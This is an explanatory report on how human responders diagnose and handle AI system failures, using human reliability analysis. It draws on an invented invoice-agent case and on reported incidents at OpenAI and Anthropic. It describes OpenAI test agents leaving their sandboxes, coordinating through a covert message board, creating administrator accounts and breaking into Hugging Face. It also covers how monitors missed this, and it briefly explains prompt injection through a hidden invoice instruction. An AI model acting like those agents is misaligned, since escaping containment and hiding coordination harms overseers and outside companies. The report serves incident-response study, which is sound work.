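# How People Respond to AI System Failures Under Stress, and How to Estimate Their Error Rates

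## What responders do when an AI system fails

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system fails, or does something nobody told it to do, and people have to intervene because it is causing or threatening harm. Responders are the people who diagnose, stop or repair the system. Most are engineers who maintain the software around a model. They work at short notice, sometimes in the middle of the night, with a partial view of what the system has done. Their success depends partly on their own state (how tired they are, how often they have practised) and partly on their situation (how much time they have, what they are permitted to switch off, whether their screens show the right information).

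Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying the errors people can make in a task and estimating how likely they are. Engineers and psychologists developed it mainly for nuclear power plants. They already had failure probabilities for pumps and valves, but a risk assessment that left out the operators would have missed much of the risk. The people on call when an AI system fails can also make errors, and estimating how likely those errors are requires first knowing what responders do.

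### One incident, from first sign to restoration

In an invented case, a software company sells an agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out actions) that pays invoices. The agent runs on a model that the company rents from a model developer. One customer, a furniture wholesaler, lets the agent pay suppliers from the wholesaler's bank account. At 02:10 on a Tuesday, an alert wakes the software company's on-call engineer because payments for the wholesaler are running at four times their usual rate. The bank will release the night's payments at 02:40, after which nobody can recall them.

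The sign here is the alert, but it could as easily have been a phone call from the wholesaler or a puzzled email from a supplier whose ordering portal the agent had entered. Outside victims like that supplier may learn of the failure very late. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion column from late 2026, reports delays in real cases: 72 days before anyone detected a false tip that an Anthropic model had sent to Philadelphia police, 84 days before OpenAI notified Australia of a breach, and about four months before Google confirmed a breach by its Gemini model. The columnist, an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026. He says about half of them reached an outside party, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing company Hugging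 Face. The tallies are his own, and he has a professional interest in the subject. Still, with delays this long, responders can wait longer for a usable sign than they spend on everything they do afterwards.

The engineer then has to work out what is happening and what response it calls for. She must choose at once what to look at, what to preserve, and whether to treat this as one faulty system or part of something larger. The Hacker News' *The First 90 Seconds* (2026), a practitioner's account of ordinary computer intrusions, stresses these early choices and adds that they return each time responders find another affected system. The account is based on one person's experience, without measurements, but it is consistent with *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022), which notes how hard it is to tell the early stages of a serious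 cyber incident from an everyday one. By 02:25 the engineer has found eleven invoices that the agent paid twice. She has also found that it used a login left in an old file to open a supplier's portal and change an order, so another company is now involved.

The engineer can pause the agent for this one wholesaler on her own authority. Pausing it for every customer would leave hundreds of firms with unpaid bills, so that decision belongs to the incident commander, who takes charge of a large response, assigns the work and settles such trade-offs. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production and how much harm doing nothing would cause. Without that preparation, the commander has to weigh unfamiliar consequences under time pressure. Ten more minutes of diagnosis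 might show that the fault is confined to one customer, but would use a third of the time the team started with.

At 02:30 the commander orders a full pause. The engineer saves the logs first, because wiping and rebuilding the machine before then may destroy the only record of what the agent did. She then pauses the agent, revokes its bank credential and the stray login, and asks the wholesaler to have the bank hold the batch. Several steps have to be taken by others. The wholesaler has to call its own bank, and the supplier has to check its own portal, whose logs nobody else holds. Only the model developer can pull the model's internal records or withdraw a faulty version. Coalition for Secure AI (2026) accordingly separates the provider's responsibilities from the consumer's in its response framework. SANS, a security training organisation, suggests that customers settle in advance whom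 they would call and what they would ask for if a vendor's internal test breached their systems.

The bank holds the batch at 02:38. Restoration, which means returning the system to safe service, takes the rest of the week. The engineers fix the flaw that let the agent use the old login, the model developer looks for the cause of the double payments, and the commander decides when customers may switch the agent on again. If a second supplier rings on Wednesday, part of the team goes back to diagnosis.

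### Four kinds of event

The same invoice agent could go wrong in other ways, and the right first move differs.

An AI system's output may get worse while the service stays up. For example, after a model update, it might misread one invoice total in fifty instead of one in a thousand. Responders have to compare recent work with older work, go back to the earlier version, and then find the incorrect payments already made. They usually have time to do this carefully, but they may never start because no alarm sounds.

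In an outage, the model stops responding, and everyone notices within minutes. The harm comes from work left undone, so responders restore service by switching to a second model or having clerks pay bills by hand.

A harmful action by the agent, as in the Tuesday case, calls for nearly the opposite response. The system is still running, and each further minute may add to the damage, so responders stop it first and investigate afterwards. A quick restart is often sensible in an outage, but here it could let the agent repeat the action.

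Finally, somebody may attack the system. For example, a fraudulent supplier might hide text in an invoice that tells the agent to send payments to a new bank account. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI system will read. Stopping the agent is not enough, because the attacker can send the next invoice to another customer. Responders also have to block the channel the attacker used, keep evidence and look for other victims. A team that mistakes the attack for degraded output may go back to last month's model and leave the malicious invoice in the queue.

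At a May 2026 workshop of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, two of its staff proposed a coarser division. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separates attacks on AI, where AI is the object, from harm through misuse or malfunction, where AI is the subject. Its examples of malfunction range from hallucinations to operational failures in critical infrastructure. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, similarly separates intentional attacks from unintentional failures. Sorting by cause helps an organisation decide which rules apply and which specialists it needs. At 02:15 the engineer doesn't yet know the cause, so she has to act on what the event looks like.

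### What US agencies count as a control incident

In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave one of these events an official name in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order told agencies to use the term in official communications.

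The agencies define an SI control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures may be explicit or implicit, and are meant either to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. An event can be an incident even if it harms no outsiders. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

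US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system, or that breaks security law or policy. NIST, NSA and CISA treat a system or its information as the target of a cybersecurity incident, and the AI system as the source of a control incident. One event can be both. When the invoice agent entered the supplier's portal, it was a control incident for the software company and a cybersecurity incident for the supplier. A control incident can also happen without a break-in, as when an agent moves physical machinery or makes payments without authorisation.

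The agencies don't count prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident, because an adversary supplied the instruction and they treat the resulting action as instructed. The TechRadar columnist objects that this leaves a blind spot for the affected companies, to whom it makes little difference why an agent got into their systems. He has a point about the victims, but responders have a different problem, which is that they learn which definition applies only when diagnosis is well advanced. A wrong payment can look the same on the screen whether the agent made it unprompted or followed a hidden line of text. "Control incident" is also much narrower than "AI incident", which includes degraded output and outages.

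### What makes these incidents hard for people

The same May workshop drew more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. NIST published the findings on 2 November 2026 as Internal Report 8621. NIST's publication notice, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), describes the report as an account of participants' views on current practice and its gaps. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the report concludes that response life cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI".

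Speed is one reason. Participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. If an agent does all its damage in forty seconds and a person needs five minutes to log in, only an automatic limit will help. Many incidents cause harm in stages, though. Nobody could have prevented the agent's first wrong payment on Tuesday, but people had half an hour to stop the money leaving the bank.

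Another reason is that the behaviour may not repeat. An engineer who suspects a fault in ordinary software often tries to reproduce it. This can be difficult with AI systems because they can produce different outputs under similar conditions, as ExecutiveGov reports from the workshop. If the agent misbehaves in one run out of twenty, and the runs are independent, the chance that ten reruns all look normal is about 60 per cent (0.95^10). The engineer would need 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. This also affects restoration. The October guidance, as summarised by National Law Review, suggests replaying the incident to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught it. Replaying the recorded actions can test that, but a few new runs of the agent that look normal are much weaker evidence.

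Responders to an ordinary intrusion often cut the affected machine off from the network. Participants pointed out that isolating one host may not be enough to stop an agent, which may hold credentials for a bank, a mail service and several suppliers' portals. They wanted responders to find everything the agent has authority to do and withdraw that authority. This is harder, because responders need an accurate list of the agent's permissions before they can be sure it has stopped.

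The evidence responders need may be missing or held by another organisation. Conventional monitoring covers networks, machines and user accounts, and may not capture a planted instruction or a change in a model's behaviour. Model providers, cloud companies and resellers may each hold part of the record, and a customer may have no right to it unless its contract grants one. The prompts and outputs that would explain the event can also contain private information, which gives organisations a reason not to keep them. MeriTalk reports that participants recognised this conflict between keeping records and protecting privacy, and asked for clear responsibilities across vendors. NIST plans to revise its standard guide to incident response, with one part for cybersecurity incidents and possibly a second for misuse and malfunction, but has set no deadlines.

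All of this is testimony from people who do the work or study it, and it is decent evidence of where responders struggle. It doesn't measure how often they fail, because nobody at the workshop was timing responders or counting their mistakes.

### The vocabulary of human reliability

Human reliability analysis (HRA) starts with the human error probability, the chance that a person or team fails a defined task when the task arises. If on-call engineers revoke the wrong credential in 6 drills out of 200, the estimate for that task is 6/200, or 0.03. The task has to be specific, such as "revoke the invoice agent's bank credential within eight minutes of the order," because a vague task like "handle the incident well" can't have an error probability.

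A performance shaping factor is a condition that raises or lowers the probability of human error. For example, if a company renamed a credential in March but its written instructions still use the old name, an engineer following them is more likely to revoke the wrong credential, even though she is as competent as she was before the change.

Available time runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the last moment when a response can still prevent the harm. On Tuesday it ran from 02:10 to 02:40. A log line at 01:50 doesn't count as a usable sign, because nobody had any reason to read it. Diagnosis took fifteen minutes, the decision five and execution eight, which left two minutes to spare. If the alert had come at 02:15, the same team, working equally well, would have been three minutes late. Analysts therefore compare the time available with the time a response needs before they ask about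 slips and misjudgements. If even the fastest response takes too long, the error probability is 1, however skilled the team is.

Incident response and HRA use the word "recovery" differently. In incident response it means getting systems back into service, and NIST, NSA and CISA use "Recover" as the heading for that stage. In HRA it means catching and correcting a human error before it has consequences. If the engineer revokes the wrong credential at 02:33 and a colleague spots it at 02:35, that is a recovery in the HRA sense. From here on, "recovery" has only the HRA meaning, and "restoration" means the return to service. Confusing the two would spoil an estimate, because even an excellent plan for restoring the agent does not make a responder's mistakes less likely or help catch them.

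These ideas come from nuclear plants, which change slowly. Their crews train together on simulators and follow written procedures for faults that engineers have analysed in advance. People who respond to AI failures work in different conditions. The invoice agent may run on a different model next month, the people responding to its failure work for four companies and may never have spoken, and the agent keeps acting while they think. An analyst therefore has to justify using HRA here for each task. The case is fairly good for revoking a credential from a checklist, which resembles closing a valve from a procedure, and a company can run drills to check the borrowed error rate. The case is much weaker for deciding, at 02:25 with only half the logs, whether an agent acted on its own or on someone's hidden instruction.

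## How responders diagnose a failure, and why they get it wrong

A responder may correctly identify what is happening and still misjudge how to respond. On-call staff at OpenAI probably did this on 27 June 2026, when they traced a strange alert to one of the company's own tests and advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face.

### From a cue to an explanation

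In the invented invoice case, the engineer first had to notice the alert about the high payment rate and take it seriously. She then compared it with what she had seen before. Suppliers often send many bills at the end of the month, so a high payment rate could be normal. Next she needed an explanation specific enough to check, such as "the agent is working through a backlog" or "the agent is paying bills twice". Then she had to check it and drop it if the evidence contradicted it. Responders usually repeat these steps several times.

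A check is only useful if its result would differ from one explanation to another. Suppose the engineer thinks a backlog is nine times as likely as a fault. Watching the payment rate can't help her, because both explanations predict a high rate. Looking for duplicate payments can. Say a faulty agent would leave duplicates 60 per cent of the time, and a backlog only 1 per cent of the time. The rule for updating is:

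odds of a fault after the check = odds before × (chance of the result if there is a fault ÷ chance of the result if there is a backlog)

If she finds duplicates, the odds of a fault rise from 1/9 to about 6.7 to 1 (1/9 × 0.60/0.01), which makes a fault 87 per cent likely. The inputs are made up, and responders don't do this calculation at 02:15, but it shows why they can learn more from one look at the right ledger than from an hour studying the original alarm.

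Experienced people often don't compare explanations. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about difficult decisions and found that they seldom weighed one option against another. Klein called their method recognition-primed decision making. When a commander recognises a fire as a familiar type, he has a sense of which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what usually works. He imagines carrying out the usual action, and if he foresees no problem he gives the order. If the fire then behaves unexpectedly, he takes that as a sign that he has misread it.

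This is fast and often works well, but it depends on experience with similar cases. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, agreed in 2009 that expert intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular and people have had the chance to learn its regularities. An engineer who has restarted the same database forty times meets both conditions. In May 2026 nobody had much experience with supposedly isolated agents leaving each other notes and pooling their efforts. When nobody remembers a case that fits, responders are likely to settle on the most similar one they do remember.

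### Fixation and scattered knowledge

Fixation means keeping an explanation after the evidence contradicts it. Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described three forms of it in 1990. Some people reinterpret every new finding to fit a single explanation. Others try one explanation after another but never the right one. Others insist that nothing is seriously wrong, which is hard for observers to notice because these people take no action. Fixation is partly stubbornness, but it also happens because people's explanations affect where they look. If the invoice engineer believes there is a backlog, she opens the supplier queue, finds plenty of bills, and has no particular reason to open the login records.

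Diagnosis can also fail when nobody is fixated, because no single person has enough of the facts. In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose between imaginary candidates for student president. No member was given enough information to identify the best candidate alone. Most groups chose somebody else, largely because they talked about what everyone already knew. The students were in the same room, but responders may not know that a colleague with the missing fact exists. Someone on another team might have noticed in March that the invoice agent could read old login files. He could have saved the on-call engineer several minutes on Tuesday, but she had no reason to call him.

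### OpenAI's judgements, May to July 2026

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 sets out what its staff saw and did on each date, but very little of what they were thinking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially no employee reasoning. The outside reviewers can't fill this gap, because OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their scope. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with a researcher from Redwood Research, examines the agents. We therefore have OpenAI's account of the judgements its staff made, but mostly have to infer their reasons.

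The agents in the main incident were taking ExploitGym, a test that requires a model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. They ran in sandboxes, which are isolated computers, but all of them could install software from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted internally. From 12 May, agents used that server to leave each other notes, creating what OpenAI calls a message board.

Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI doesn't say what the team concluded or whom it told. There were at least two possible explanations. One training run may have had a loose setting, which could be fixed by tightening it. Or agents may have been learning in general to use shared services this way, in which case the same behaviour would appear in unrelated runs. Searching Artifactory for notes from other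 runs would have helped the team distinguish between these explanations.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, which is an attempt to find out which network connections on a set of machines will answer. Responders investigated it well. They traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

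Their reasons for thinking so are not on record. Plausibly, they saw the activity as normal because ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so an alert about hacking could look like a sign that the test was working. If so, this was the third form of fixation that De Keyser and Woods describe. The responders needed to distinguish agents attacking their assigned targets from agents attacking a service that other people's work depended on. A list of Artifactory's administrator accounts would have helped considerably, because agents had created two of them the evening before. Even without that list, the responders already knew that agents were using the server for something other than installing packages.

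This case is awkward but useful for human reliability analysis because it shows that whether a response counts as an error depends on where the analyst decides the task ends. The team succeeded if the task was to identify the source of the alert, but probably failed if it was to decide whether the run had to stop.

Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an Artifactory outage. Responders who investigated on 5 July found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories, and add-ons that could run commands. They correctly concluded that someone or something had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions, and reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

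This was a competent repair of a compromised server, but the explanation behind it was too narrow. The leaders in charge of detection and response did not know that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered, although the late-May team had seen the board and the June responders had identified it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the rebuild cleared the message board as a side effect. This removed the most visible sign of the wider problem from the live system, though the preserved storage probably still held the notes.

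From what the leaders knew, it was natural to conclude that agents had found a hole and responders had closed it. The teams' combined information supported another explanation at least as well, that agents were persistently looking for ways out and telling each other what they found, so closing one hole would send them looking for the next. The two explanations imply different outcomes for a restart. On 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, which showed that the new block was holding against those attempts but also that something was still trying. Restarting with a few dozen agents and watching what they did on the server would have been a much better test. According to METR, OpenAI's researchers instead launched several large experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel. Agents reached the public internet again just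 after midnight UTC on 8 July, and a new message board was in use that afternoon.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Its role shaped the question, because a customer wants to know what it has lost. Someone who suspected that the intruder was OpenAI's own test would have searched OpenAI's outgoing traffic for connections to Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, or asked Hugging Face for the addresses and accounts the intruder had used.

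The alert that led to the diagnosis came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned unusual use of identities connected with Artifactory. At that point OpenAI had no indication of a link to Hugging Face. Responders tied the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert, before they understood everything that had happened. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account at an outside company, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own break-in.

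The decisive evidence was that the same stolen credentials turned up in both incidents, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the two were unrelated. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. The credential match came to light largely by accident, because responders were warning another company about leaked passwords.

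METR's team went to OpenAI's offices three times and substantially revised its explanation after each return visit. The team first thought "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the agents' messages, was a stage in a collective project. On the third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name. Their first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the known intrusion and was poorly suited to finding out what else the agents had been doing, so OpenAI later supplied 1,196 selected by use of the message board. The two organisations also describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for answers to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Both teams had weeks and enormous records to work with, so an on-call engineer with an hour and a port-sweep alert is unlikely to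 produce a better diagnosis.

OpenAI has since changed what it asks of responders. It is writing escalation triggers that include unauthorised coordination between agents, so the next on-call engineer will have a pattern to look for. It also plans to specify more precisely which teams must take part and who may pause a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule changes what happens when diagnosis is unfinished, but doesn't improve diagnosis itself. It moves the burden of proof from the person who wants to stop the run to the person who wants to continue it, which leads to more needless pauses. Under such a rule, the June team should have paused the run, because it had confirmed that the activity was real, but only if someone had graded the port sweep as severe.

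### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, told some of them how it had ended, and asked how likely each possible ending had been. People who had heard an ending rated it as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't heard it. This bias is a particular problem for anyone judging responders, because a postmortem lists four or five relevant signals in a row and leaves out everything else that was happening at the time.

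Shorter accounts of the OpenAI case make stronger claims about the early warnings. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post of the same day, it writes "should" instead of "could". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. Constantin (2026) goes further than either OpenAI statement in the headline *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An earlier response might not have prevented the breach, because it might have led to an earlier version of the July repair, and the agents might have found another way round it a week sooner.

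One way to correct for hindsight is to ask how often the same cue had been harmless. Suppose OpenAI's monitoring produces 300 port-sweep alerts a year from hacking tests, and one of them marks the start of something serious. A responder who always lets the test run will be right 299 times, and will appear to have good judgement until the serious one occurs. The real figure isn't public, so nobody can say how unreasonable the advice of 27 June was, given that alert alone.

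The June responders had reason to act even without hindsight. They knew that agents in a test meant to be isolated were exchanging messages through a shared server. This was outside the test's design, so they should at least have called whoever designed the isolation. The 5 July leaders are easier to excuse because they reasoned sensibly from the information they had. The failure was that what two earlier groups knew had not reached them. The question to Hugging Face on 17 July is the most forgivable, since even a specialist who had investigated the agents' behaviour later wrote in the blog Planned Obsolescence about what had surprised her.

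Warnings written before a failure are better evidence of what was foreseeable, because knowledge of the outcome can't have influenced them. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times story about two employees who emailed executives months earlier. They were worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as fast as possible. If the story is right, somebody foresaw the gap in monitoring, but that doesn't show that anybody foresaw what a port sweep in June would mean, or that the on-call staff had heard of the emails.

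Replays of an incident also have a hindsight problem. OpenAI ran the recorded activity through its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning and actions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used the investigation's findings to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, and some of that tuning probably carried over to the replay. A more convincing case came in September, when monitors flagged a different model's unexpected internet access within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Still, a quick alert only helps with the first step of diagnosis. On 27 June, the alert arrived and people understood where it came from.

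### Three faults at once at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, some answers from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, got worse, although the service stayed up. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how long it took the company's engineers to find out why. Some users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked much like the usual ones. By late August the complaints were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation, which eventually found three separate faults in the systems that run the model. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku in the table are different versions of Claude.

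| Fault | Began | Effect | Versions affected | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed 4 September, with some platforms finished later |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Stray characters, such as Thai in an English answer, and obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
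| Compiler fault | 25–26 August | The software that picks the next word sometimes lost the most probable one | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

An engineer who suspects a single cause looks for something the complaints share, such as a date, a version or a type of server. Here they had nothing in common, because the faults differed in all of these and produced different symptoms at different rates. For a few days at the end of August, Sonnet 4 users may have been affected by all three faults at once. The misrouting was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. Some users therefore had repeated problems while others noticed none, and both groups were reporting honestly. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this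 period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way a service spreads requests over its servers, and it sent more requests to the wrong servers. Misrouting had affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at the start, and it affected 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. Complaints jumped on the 29th, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with the change. That's understandable, since load balancing isn't supposed to affect how well a model writes. Sorting the bad answers by the server that produced them would have pointed to the misrouting quickly, but Anthropic says it had no clear way to connect the online complaints with each of its recent changes.

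The company's own quality tests didn't show what users were describing. One reason is that Claude often corrects an isolated mistake as it goes along, so the final answer still passes. Another is chance variation in test scores. Suppose, using invented accuracy figures, that Claude normally gets 80 per cent of a test's questions right, but only 40 per cent of those that are misrouted. If 0.8 per cent of questions are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.32 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. Engineers would need to run about 250,000 questions on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If 16 per cent were misrouted, fewer than 700 would be enough. So a test can be good at catching a broken model and nearly useless for catching one that fails on one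 request in 125. A test that runs outside the live service, without its routing, wouldn't show this fault however many questions it had. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The controls are reasonable, but they made the fault harder to diagnose because engineers often couldn't examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce it. They had to rely more on complaints that users chose to send, which are neither a complete nor a random sample.

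The compiler fault also shows how finding one real cause can lead engineers to miss another. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most probable next word sometimes vanished under certain settings, and they put in a workaround. In August 2025 they traced this to two parts of the calculation working at different numerical precision. They fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had dealt with the root cause. The mismatch was real, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the step that picks out the most probable words, and removing the workaround exposed that fault to users. The deeper fault came and went depending on what operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so an engineer who switched them on to look for the fault could change its behaviour.

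Anthropic's public notices show its diagnosis changing during the incident. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) records that by 9 September the company had declared two issues resolved, one in Sonnet 4 and one in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. On 12 September, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), it announced that the second issue had also affected Opus 3. It closed the incident on 17 September. The engineers were right about the faults they had found but assumed too soon that they knew how far those faults extended, as OpenAI's engineers did with their 5 July repair.

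The responders never managed to reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution. Reverting was easy, so they didn't need to be sure that the fault affected the model.

### Why two cases give no error rate

OpenAI's staff made perhaps five important judgements between late May and 20 July, and three or four of them look wrong or incomplete. We can't estimate the chance of a wrong diagnosis from this count, because it is biased towards failures. OpenAI published its report because diagnosis had gone badly enough for agents to break into another company. When an engineer correctly decides that a port sweep is harmless, nobody publishes a report about it. Neither company has published how many times its staff faced such judgements, so we also lack the total needed to calculate an error rate.

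The judgements within one incident aren't separate trials either. The leaders on 5 July went wrong partly because knowledge from May and June had not reached them, so counting all three occasions as independent errors would count one communication breakdown several times. An analyst also can't pool the judgements from the two companies, because deciding whether a hacking test is out of control and finding three software faults from many complaints are different tasks, with different evidence and very different amounts of time.

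The cases are better evidence of the kinds of error to look for than of how often they occur. Responders can identify an event correctly but misjudge what to do about it. They can repair the part they understand and restart too early. Another team may have the fact that would change their minds, or it may be in a conversation they aren't allowed to read. All of these errors have already happened, so a study of AI incidents should include them. To estimate the rates, companies would have to record each judgement when responders make it, including the routine ones, and check later which were right. Nuclear analysts have had simulators for this, and their diagnosis error rates come partly from them.

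## What stress and shortage of time do to performance

When the alert woke the invoice engineer at 02:10, she had thirty minutes before the bank released the money. She was tired, hadn't expected trouble, and soon had to watch several things at once. An analyst needs a separate word for each of these conditions, which people tend to lump together as "stress", because they have different remedies. For example, a longer deadline won't make someone who has been awake for twenty hours any less tired.

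Stress here means a person's reaction to a situation that seems threatening and that they may not be able to handle. Time pressure means having to work faster than usual. Workload is how much a task demands of someone's attention at once. Surprise comes when events don't match expectations, and fatigue is reduced capacity after too little sleep, long hours or night work. Several of these often occur together, but researchers have mostly studied them one at a time, in students, pilots, drivers and doctors.

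### Stress

Under threat, people concentrate on whatever seems most important and notice less of everything else. In 1971 Gershon Weltman and colleagues put volunteers in a pressure chamber and led them to believe it was simulating a dive to 60 feet, though the pressure never changed. The volunteers did as well as a control group on a task in the centre of their view but missed more of the lights at its edge. This narrowing can help a responder who is already looking at the right thing. It could help the invoice engineer ignore a busy chat channel and stay with the payment ledger. But it would have hurt her if it had kept her from noticing the stray login, which was unrelated to the payment rate that woke her.

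Stress also reduces working memory, the ability to hold and use a few facts at one time. In 2008, Daniela Schoofs and colleagues had some of a group of 40 men give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of a panel. All 40 then watched a series of digits and judged whether each one matched the digit two or three places earlier. The stressed men were slower and made more mistakes. Grant Shields and colleagues pooled 51 studies of acute stress in 2016 and found a small average reduction in working memory, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The effect on responders could be larger, because experimenters can't ethically frighten people as much as a real disaster might, or smaller, because responders have practice that the volunteers lacked.

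Stressed people also rely more on habit. In a 2009 experiment by Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf, some volunteers held a hand in ice water while someone watched and filmed them. All the volunteers then learned which of two choices tended to produce chocolate milk and which tended to produce orange juice. Next, they ate food of one of those flavours until they had had enough of it. Unstressed people began to avoid the choice that led to that flavour, but stressed people kept making it. Similarly, a stressed responder might restart a harmful agent because restarting usually fixes an outage.

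Finally, people under stress skip checks even when they aren't in a hurry. In a 1987 study with no time limit, Giora Keinan gave 101 students multiple-choice problems and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students were more likely to answer before they had looked at all the options, and they went through the options in a less orderly way. People who diagnose a failure this way may skip the correct explanation.

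Most evidence about incident responders comes from surveys. In a 2022 survey commissioned by IBM, about two-thirds of more than 1,000 cybersecurity responders reported stress or anxiety in their daily lives. The answers were self-reported, and IBM sells security services. The survey also covered how people felt over months, so it can't show whether they skipped a check during a particular incident. A company could find that out in its own drills by recording heart rates, response times and errors together.

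### Time pressure and workload

A person can feel rushed without being short of time. Dalal ALQahtani and colleagues showed this in 2016 with about forty hospital doctors in training, who each diagnosed eight written cases. The researchers kept telling one group that it was behind schedule. Those doctors averaged 96 seconds per case, with an average accuracy score of 0.33, while the other group averaged 152 seconds and scored 0.51. An incident commander who asks for news every two minutes may have the same effect on an engineer, even if the harm is still an hour away.

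Experience gives some protection against time pressure. In 1988 Roberta Calderwood, Gary Klein and Beth Crandall compared the moves of strong and weaker chess players in normal games and in very fast ones. The quality of the strong players' moves fell less when they had only seconds to think. This fits Klein's findings about fire commanders, but few people who respond to AI failures have comparable experience.

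Workload can stop people noticing an alarm. In a study published in 2014, Frédéric Dehais and colleagues had 28 pilots make two simulated landings. An alarm sounded during both, and one landing also involved windshear, a sudden and dangerous change in the wind. All 28 pilots noticed the alarm when it was the only problem, but 11 (39 per cent) failed to report it or react properly when it came during the windshear. The pilots could hear well, so a louder alarm might not have helped much. For the invoice engineer, the practical remedy is to have a second person watch for new alerts while she deals with the first.

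### Surprise and fatigue

In most drills, people know roughly what is coming, so they perform better than they would in a real event. In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator, using emergencies the pilots had practised many times, such as a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The pilots responded promptly and similarly when an emergency came as it did in training, but when the same emergency came unexpectedly, many responded late or wrongly, and their responses varied widely. In a 2017 study of 20 airline pilots by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, more pilots departed from the standard steps for recovering from a stall when it surprised them than when they expected it.

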